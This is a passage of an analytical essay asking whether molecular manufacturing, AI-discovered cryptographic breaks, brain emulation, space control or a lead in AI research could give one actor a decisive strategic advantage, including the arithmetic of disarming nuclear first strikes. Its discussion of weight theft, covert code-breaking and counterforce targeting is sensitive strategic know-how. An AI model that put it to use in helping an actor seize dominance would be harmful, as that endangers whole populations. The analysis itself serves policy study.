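The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued from 2001 that the kind of assemblers Drexler proposed were impossible. He said that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once, that a machine would have no room for enough "fingers" to do this, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler answered that his designs needed no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions precisely. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or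 crystalline silicon.

Neither man proved his case. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast such systems would run, how many errors they would make or what they could build. The military argument depends on these properties; for example, a replicator that took a year to copy itself would give its owner very little advantage.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a factory that could make copies of itself and larger versions, and argues that existing engineering could supply nearly all of it. The exception is the fabricator, which would build components molecule by molecule and which everything else depends on.

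Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a fabricator. Physicists at IBM moved single atoms in 1989, and in December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported making a small quantum processor by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon with near-atomic precision. Biochemists fold DNA into chosen shapes and use AI to design new proteins. None of this work has produced a general-purpose machine that can build another of its kind.

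Few people have tried to build an assembler. Freitas and Merkle, who support the idea, wrote in 2004 that no country had a programme to design one and no university had a related project. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a review on the EA Forum, describes the small group of scientists who tried to build this sort of machinery from diamond-like carbon and struggled with the most basic steps. The lack of progress is therefore only modest evidence that assemblers are impossible, but it is better evidence that nobody will have one soon without a large programme or a lot of help from AI.

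### Code-breaking

A single mathematical discovery could let one actor break the encryption of every system that relies on the same algorithm. The actor could keep the discovery secret and wouldn't need a new kind of factory to use it.

An attacker who could read all of a rival's traffic would learn its plans, its negotiating position and the location of many of its forces. If the discovery also broke digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, the attacker could pass off malicious software as a genuine update. But the attacker could not read what the rival sent by courier, said in a closed room or protected with a different algorithm, and would still have to defeat the forces it had located. Each time the attacker acted on a secret, the rival might also realize that its messages were being read.

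The Second World War is the best-known test of whether code-breaking can give one side a decisive advantage. Britain and the United States read a large share of Germany's enciphered messages. Harry Hinsley, a code-breaker who became the official historian of British intelligence, thought this shortened the war by at least two years, but the Allies still needed armies to win it. Their access was also fragile. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies could not read that traffic for about ten months, while German code-breakers were reading British convoy signals.

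AI has made the question topical again. In July 2026 researchers used a Claude model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic published a more alarming result, an attack on the mathematics behind the codes meant to protect against quantum computers.

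If anyone builds a large quantum computer, it will break much of the encryption now in use, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the schemes faster but might help an attacker.

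Anthropic's algorithm exploits that pattern. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This growth, called quasi-polynomial, is far slower than cryptographers had expected of any attack. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains why the standards nevertheless survive. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. The older attacks are also infeasible in practice, but they need vastly fewer operations. The new attack gains its advantage as *n* grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding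 components.

CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends that users continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine codes based on different kinds of mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and it told organisations to speed up the switch to them.

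A second discovery, still unpublished, may matter more. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that this was separate from Anthropic's lattice work. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls the discovery new and valid in Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), and says that Britain learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer, but he expects its use to remain "the domain of national security".

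A few companies and governments may now know how to weaken encryption that others still rely on, which is about as close as this route has come to a real case. An actor seeking domination would have kept that knowledge secret, but the companies disclosed it to the US government, which publicly urged people to change their encryption.

How long such a secret would stay useful depends mostly on how quickly other people replace their algorithms. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to do this while systems keep running. Whitehouse says about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But the official deadlines for the most important systems are 2030 in Britain and 2030 to 2031 in the United States, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish. A code-breaker might therefore have several years to use the secret. Replacing an algorithm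 also does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later.

Code-breaking could greatly help an actor that was already strong. It does not meet Pimpale's test by itself, because being able to read a laboratory's messages does not give an actor the power to shut it down.

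### Copying brains and improving them

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. It could bring many of the benefits of AGI without anyone having to understand how intelligence works. A government with one emulated weapons designer could make a thousand copies and, with good enough computers, run them faster than any living person thinks. Yudkowsky worried about nanotechnology partly because someone with a small lead in it could build extremely compact computers and fill them with emulated researchers. He roughly guessed that a cubic metre of these computers, running on about a megawatt, would hold enough emulated researchers to outnumber a living team.

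How sudden the change would be depends on whether scanners, models of how brain cells behave, or computers are ready last. If computers are last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and many groups will expect them. If the cell models are last, plenty of cheap hardware will already be available, and the first group to succeed could run huge numbers of copies almost immediately. Hanson and colleagues argued about both cases in 2008.

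The main obstacle is the biology. In 2024 an international team published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A map alone is also not enough. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but more than thirty years later they still could not reproduce the animal's full behaviour from it, partly because the map did not show how strong each connection is or how the cells change with experience.

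Making people more intelligent would be easier to start but would take much longer to produce an advantage. A country could use genetic tests to select embryos for intelligence, and would eventually have more exceptional scientists. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might add around 11 IQ points, provided that genetic predictions became far better than they were. But the children would need at least twenty years to grow up and train, and in that time other countries would notice and could open their own clinics. A drug or brain implant that worked on adults would be quicker, but it would have to make people better at original research, which is much harder than raising their scores on a memory test.

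### Control of space

Armed forces depend on satellites for communication, navigation and finding targets. A country that could destroy everyone else's satellites, protect its own and shoot down any rocket carrying replacements would have a large advantage on the ground. If it could also intercept ballistic missiles, it would weaken its rivals' main protection. Gubrud considers a rapid build-up of space weapons the most destabilising military prospect of the century, because opposing weapons in orbit would be so close together and could strike so fast. He thinks the most useful step in arms control, apart from nuclear disarmament, would be a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons there but not conventional ones.

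The longer-term argument is about resources. If self-copying machines could turn the Moon or the asteroids into factories, whoever got there first might end up with more industry than the whole Earth. Hanson's objection is especially strong here, since a young space colony would depend on the Earth for almost everything complicated. Gubrud adds that trying to seize an empire in space would start a war on Earth, and that the settlers might be its first targets.

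Even control of nearby space would be hard to win and hold. Satellites follow predictable paths and have little protection. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile and created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, which endangered everyone's spacecraft, including China's. A satellite in low orbit is over any given target for only a few minutes at a time, so a weapon system that was always within range would need hundreds or thousands of satellites, and rivals would see them being launched. Existing leads in space have not brought much political power. SpaceX has launched most of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in recent years, but it still depends on the US government for its launch licences.

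### The five questions

Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but disease crosses borders and would endanger the attacker's own population. The weapons also would not give the attacker a way to govern the survivors.

The table answers the five questions from the start of this discussion for the remaining candidates. The answers for molecular manufacturing and brain emulation assume that these technologies work.

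| Technology | Lead needed | Material inputs | Time before it could be decisive | Survives retaliation? | Lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Days to months if copying is fast, years if slow | A working assembler, common elements, a lot of energy | Days to months after the first good replicator | Perhaps, if it disarms rivals first | Only if the leader stops rivals before they catch up |
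| Code-breaking | One secret discovery | Computers, in some cases a large quantum computer | Immediate for intelligence, never decisive alone | No | Until rivals change algorithms |
| Brain emulation | Months or years, less if hardware is already cheap | Scanners and very large computers | Months to years, to turn research into weapons | Not without new weapons | Until rivals steal or repeat the work |
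| Cognitive enhancement | Decades | Clinics and genetic data, or drugs and implants | Twenty years or more for embryo selection | No | Poorly, since rivals can copy it |
| Control of space | Several years | Rockets, launch sites, satellite factories | Years, in full view | Only with very good missile defence | While the holder can stop new launches |

Molecular manufacturing is the only one that might be decisive without help, and it is also one of the furthest from existing.

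### Would AI arrive first?

If any technology reaches a decisive level, AI will probably get there first. AI models are already finding new attacks on codes, while nobody has built an assembler or emulated a human brain. Much of the work remaining on those two is difficult design and analysis, which advanced AI would speed up. AI might also make the assembler unnecessary. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that a fully automated industrial system can in principle copy itself, though more slowly than a molecular one. A leader in AI could then use ordinary factories and robots to get most of what Drexler's leading force was supposed to have.

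Another technology could still come before AI if governments halted or greatly slowed AI development but left other research alone. If assemblers came first, they might quickly lead to AI anyway. Yudkowsky expected that somebody with nanocomputers would create a dangerous AI through sheer computing power.

Another technology can also matter if it arrives after advanced AI. An AI that had designed an assembler would still need a laboratory to build it in, so the difficulty of the chemistry would partly determine how much advantage a lead in AI gave. Gubrud thought assemblers would be more dangerous if they came after advanced AI, because the step from breakthrough to mass deployment would probably be too quick to control. He thought an early arrival would give the world a better chance to get used to factories that copy themselves.

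The weaker technologies could also change who wins the race to advanced AI. A government that could secretly read a leading laboratory's messages might learn its methods or get the passwords that protect its models, and then close in weeks a gap that would otherwise have taken a year.

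## How large a lead in AI would be decisive?

According to Bostrom, whether a lead is decisive depends on how far the leading AI project is ahead of the next one and how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the first project has a superintelligence more than five months before the second begins its own takeoff, so it has no serious rival. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the second project stays close behind throughout, as do any others that start within a few years, and none gets far ahead.

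Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes to days and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a takeoff lasting months or years might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage. Pimpale's "slow" takeoff therefore falls in Bostrom's middle category.

The middle case is hard to predict because the advantage from a given lead depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose AI becomes a million times more capable over the takeoff, growing at a steady exponential rate. If the takeoff lasts *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is 10^(6*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower by the end of its takeoff. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader a thousand times as capable in a one-year takeoff, but only about twice as capable in a ten-year takeoff.

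The lead may also shrink if followers copy what the leader has done, or grow if the leader's better AI speeds up its research more than the followers' AI speeds up theirs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who want to race tend to imagine a single level of AI capability that would let whoever reaches it dominate everyone below. They suggest that if levels were numbered, an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. In that case, reaching a level first would give little advantage by itself, and dominance would depend on whether anyone could get fifteen levels ahead.

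### Why a slower takeoff might be enough

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo tries to estimate the necessary lead from military history. He uses the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He would also bet on the Germany of 1939 against the whole world of 1910.

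He concludes that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to take over the world, though no country had one. Christiano expects AI to bring change 10 to 100 times faster than industrialization did, so the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years.

In the analogy, a whole country goes back in time with its factories and trained army. An AI project that is "thirty years ahead" has thirty years' worth of designs but must build them with present-day tools, so Kokotajlo's estimate of the necessary lead is probably too short.

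A common objection is that to get so far ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which projects publish their discoveries or keep them secret, and each can use its own secrets plus everything that anyone has published.

Suppose ten ordinary projects each make ten discoveries a year and publish eight of them, while the leader makes twelve and publishes none. After three years the ten have together made 300 discoveries, more than eight times the leader's 36. But the leader can use 276, its own 36 plus the 240 that the others published, while each of the others can use only 246. The leader's margin grows by ten discoveries a year, and Kokotajlo adds that it will grow faster still if discoveries speed up research.

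This works only because the other projects publish their discoveries. If the ten projects shared everything among themselves and hid it from the leader, each would have 300 discoveries and the leader would have 36. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends so heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He also says that a successful coalition would just be another project, which could itself gain the decisive advantage. That is fair as a matter of definition, but a world in which ten countries pool their research is very different from one in which a single company gets ahead of everyone else.

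Secrecy also costs money. A project that sells nothing has no earnings to reinvest in more chips, and in a very fast-growing economy, backers who could afford it one year might be too poor the next. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies often survive for years without a profit. A company can also avoid the problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as the leading companies already do, and a government can fund a secret project from taxes.

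In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" at some point. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the leader's one-year lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution they would equal only 5 to 50 years. By that calculation, six months reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

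### What a three-month lead is worth

How much progress a lead represents depends on its length multiplied by the speed of research. If a follower reaches every milestone three months after the leader and research runs at its old pace, the leader is three months of progress ahead. If research runs twice as fast, the leader is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace, and if it runs ten times as fast, by thirty months.

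This assumes that the follower speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. It might speed up sooner by renting the leader's AI or building something nearly as good. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and then works at ten times the old pace for three months. The table shows how far ahead it ends up, with all progress measured in months at the old pace.

| Follower's speed | Follower's progress | Leader's progress | Gap at the end |
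|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 times | 15 | 30 | 18 |
| 9 times | 27 | 30 | 6 |
| 10 times | 30 | 30 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the leader is as far ahead as when it started, but the follower can now cover that distance in nine days. Faster research makes a lead more valuable only if the leader gets most of the extra speed.

### How fast research is going now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence about the current pace of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

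Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions make the estimate harder to check and are a small example of the hoarding that Kokotajlo described.

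Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

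Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms three times as fast then takes about nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

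On the same assumptions, for AI progress as a whole to be ten times as fast as before, algorithms would have to improve nineteen times as fast. That would take about 360 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory whose researchers work ten times as fast is therefore at the "twice as fast" end of the calculation about leads, where a three-month lead is equivalent to six months of progress at the old pace.

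This pace may not last long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

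METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on these forecasts, so the two are not independent. It also surprised the forecasters, who read it as showing that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in their most aggressive model. Later evidence could also surprise them by showing slower progress than they now expect.

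A shortage of computing power is the factor most likely to slow the leader's progress. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automating AI research, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that too little computing power for experiments holds back progress. But the shortage could still start to matter later, and some improvements may only appear when developers train larger models. If the leader reaches such a limit first, its followers will gain on it while it waits for more chips.

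### How far ahead the leader is

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models over open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can run because their makers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures it by finding when a commercially available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

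These numbers change over time. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its makers published the weights on 4 November, and the gap will grow until somebody releases a better open model. Several major open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) quotes an average gap between open and closed models of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, finds the best open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models were about half a year earlier.

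All of these leads are much shorter than the 20-month median in the superpower races of the Cold War. At METR's estimated pace, AI advances about as much in 93 days as it used to in six months. For 93 days to bring as much progress as thirty years of the industrial era, technology in general would have to advance about 120 times as fast as it did then. METR measured only how quickly one company's models were improving, so a doubling of that pace is little evidence of how fast shipyards or missile designers are working.

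The true lead could be longer or shorter than the tests suggest. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, so public releases give an incomplete picture. But the leader's closest rival is usually another company with a closed model, and the leader's lead over that company is probably shorter than its lead over any downloadable model.

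A score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If each country used its share to run equally good models, the United States would have about seven times as many AI workers. A three-month gap in quality could therefore come with a much larger gap in how much work the AIs do.

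Military power is even further from what these tests measure. They cover skills such as reasoning and programming, but not how many missiles and trained crews a country has, or whether its generals will trust a machine's advice. A country with a slightly worse model but far more drones might well defeat the country with the better model.

Of the AI abilities whose spread outsiders can follow, cyber ability is the closest to a military skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later anyone could download a model with similarly strong abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In the meantime the defenders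 had found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

A five-month lead was therefore long enough to be useful, and every weakness the defenders fixed made the later model a little less dangerous. An attacker could have used the same months to break into those systems, but it would have had to get everything it wanted before the defenders or its rivals had equally good models.

### Can the leader keep its secrets?

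Instead of waiting for its own researchers to catch up, a rival can steal the leader's model weights or train its own model on the leader's answers. The second method, called distillation, needs only ordinary paid access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these methods make a large lead hard to keep. They cite a scale of five security levels, on which only the fifth would protect a company from the best-funded government operations. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes.

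Lifland and colleagues also think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Losing the recipe may be worse, because stolen weights give a thief one model, which starts to go out of date immediately, while the recipe helps the thief train the next one.

Kokotajlo replies that spying will not speed up as much as research. Spies still have to get hired and win people's trust, which takes as long as it ever did. His example is the Soviet bomb, which took four years even with help from spies. He says he isn't confident about this, since AI could make spying easier or harder.

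The calculation about leads gives his reply some support. Suppose a thief needs a month to get a stolen model working. In that time the leader makes two months of old-pace progress if research runs at twice the old pace, which leaves the thief close behind, but ten months of progress if it runs at ten times the old pace. The thief also needs enough chips to use the model as intensively as its owner does, which would be hard for a country with a seventh of the computing power.

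But research has not yet sped up tenfold, and at today's pace a single successful theft could wipe out most of a three-month lead. Good security is therefore probably worth more to the leader than somewhat faster research. AI may help companies find and fix their own security weaknesses, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, but nobody knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

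Their other reason for doubting that a lead would last is that catching up may be cheaper than staying ahead. If each extra unit of computing power and data buys less improvement than the one before, the leader has to spend more on each new step while the follower copies the earlier, cheaper ones. They also give the best reply, which is that improvements in algorithms might not have the same diminishing returns, and if better AI keeps finding better algorithms, the leader could pull away. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year supports this reply, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

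### From discoveries to weapons

A leader that keeps its secrets still has to turn better AI into power over other countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives an influential estimate that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because a model of a given quality gets roughly ten times cheaper to run each year and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will therefore grow at something like the AI rate.

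Extra research effort brings diminishing returns because easy discoveries run out and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Given both effects, a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, or a little less than double every year. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, enough for more than three centuries of progress.

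This treats research as pure thought, but research also needs laboratories, prototypes and experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials. Forethought allows for these by assuming that they raise the required increase to about 10,000-fold, which is still far below what it expects AI to supply. But they could slow research much more in some fields than in others.

Forethought replies that average progress across fields could still amount to a century's worth even if some fields, such as medicine, stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. A fast average helps much less with weapons, because a missile that needs a new material cannot be built until somebody has made the material, however far mathematics has advanced.

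Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with five for research and design and five for testing and production. AI that makes research and design ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half years. Even if research and design were instant, the weapon would still take five years. Good simulations could replace some of the tests, but an army would want to see a weapon work before relying on it in a war.

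Producing a new weapon can take far more resources than designing it. The Manhattan Project spent about 4% of its money at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, and more than 80% on the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium. A perfect design in 1942 would have saved some time, but the United States would still have had to build the plants.

Faster production would require robots, or many people following an AI's instructions. Forethought expects AI to design the robots and manage the workers who build the first ones. It expects this to start fairly gradually because the early robots will depend on human labour. A leader only three months ahead might spend all that time preparing its factories.

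The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. Earlier general-purpose technologies, which like electricity are useful almost everywhere, tended to reward the countries that adopted them most widely over many years. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise Ding and Dafoe's view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. The world's best AI model is of little use to an army if its suppliers can't build drones and its officers don't know how to use them.

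People had to redesign factories to run on electricity, which took decades. AI that can do the work of engineers, planners and instructors could handle much of its own adoption, so past delays may be a poor guide to how quickly it will spread. That seems right for paperwork, training and software, but much less so for steel, explosives and engines, which somebody still has to make.

How large a lead must be to be decisive depends heavily on the weapon. If the weapon needs new factories, a few months' lead in research is probably too short, unless the leader can also produce much faster than its rivals. But the leader can copy a new cyberweapon onto thousands of computers in a day, so a three-month lead might be enough, though only against a rival whose most important weapons depend on computers that the leader can reach.

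## Could AI overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A country that has lost its air force, its computer networks and most of its army can still refuse to submit if it can destroy the winner's cities. This makes a nuclear-armed rival the hardest test for any military route to a decisive strategic advantage. The leader in AI might be able to beat every conventional army and still be unable to enforce its most important demands on Russia or China. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats overcoming nuclear deterrents and gaining a decisive strategic advantage as almost the same problem. A state that could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

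AI will probably make nuclear forces easier to find and attack. On present evidence, it is much less likely to make anyone confident enough to attack a large arsenal, unless AI advances so fast that the rival has no time to respond.

### What would have to fail

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed three ways an attacker might prevent retaliation. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could cut the networks that carry the order to fire. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

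The rival's surviving leaders might also choose not to retaliate if an attack destroyed most of their weapons but spared their cities, because the attacker could destroy the cities next. Some nuclear powers have arranged for retaliation even if their leaders are dead or out of contact. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister can order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command when the leadership stops communicating. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

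Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons and command systems counterforce. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things a successful counterforce attack has to do, all at about the same time:

- stop the rival from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
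- destroy its missile silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome the attacker's own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

### The case that AI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage "even against nuclear deterrents".

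Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technologies such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects billions of automated scientists to work through decades of military research so quickly that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would open a similar technological gap.

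The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. The part of the war most relevant to nuclear deterrence is the coalition's hunt for the trucks that launched Iraq's Scud missiles from the desert, and it went badly. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against the launchers, but the official American survey of the air war could not confirm that they had destroyed even one. Sensors are much better now, but the coalition struggled even though its technology was decades ahead of Iraq's.

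Aschenbrenner's argument that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent relies on technologies that don't exist yet. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also expects inventions that nobody can now foresee, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons remotely.

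Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, makes a more cautious argument in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). Drawing on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. This is a much smaller claim than Aschenbrenner's, because a country with no working cyberweapons could still fire its missiles. Like Ding and Dafoe, Mitre thinks that adopting a new technology well tends to matter more than inventing it.

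### Why destroying almost everything is not enough

Suppose the rival has *N* weapons and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*. On average, *N*(1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*ᴺ. The table gives the results for 200 weapons, slightly fewer than Britain has, and for 600, about as many as China had in 2025.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected survivors out of 200 | Chance that none of 200 survives | Expected survivors out of 600 | Chance that none of 600 survives |
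|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker that destroyed each of 200 weapons with 99% reliability would still expect two to survive. At 99.9% reliability, there would be almost a one in five chance that at least one survived. To be 99% sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a failure rate of about one in 20,000 per weapon.

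Strategists disagree about how much it matters if a few of a rival's nuclear weapons survive an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves very little, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, a school of thought that has long influenced American policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a government able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. No technical advance can settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what leaders want and how much they are willing to lose.

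Real weapons do not survive or fail independently. If the rival keeps its 200 warheads on ten submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of destroying every warhead is about 90%. It would be 13% if each warhead had its own independent 99% chance of being destroyed. The expected number of surviving warheads is two in both cases, but with the submarines the attacker would usually face none and occasionally face 20.

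Links can also work against the attacker. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has secretly learned to fool the attacker's sensors, and that this would save half of the rival's 200 weapons. Even if the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon not saved this way, its chance of complete success falls from 82% to 78%, and the expected number of survivors rises from 0.2 to about 5. More accurate missiles would not remove the 5% chance that about a hundred weapons survive.

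An attacker cannot test its whole plan in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The attacker can test some parts, for instance by predicting when a submarine will return to port and checking whether it does, but it cannot rehearse destroying every submarine, launcher and silo within a few minutes. Winter-Levy points out that even trying out malware on the rival's command network might look like the start of an attack. The attacker could use a model of the network instead, but the model would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network, whose design is closely guarded.

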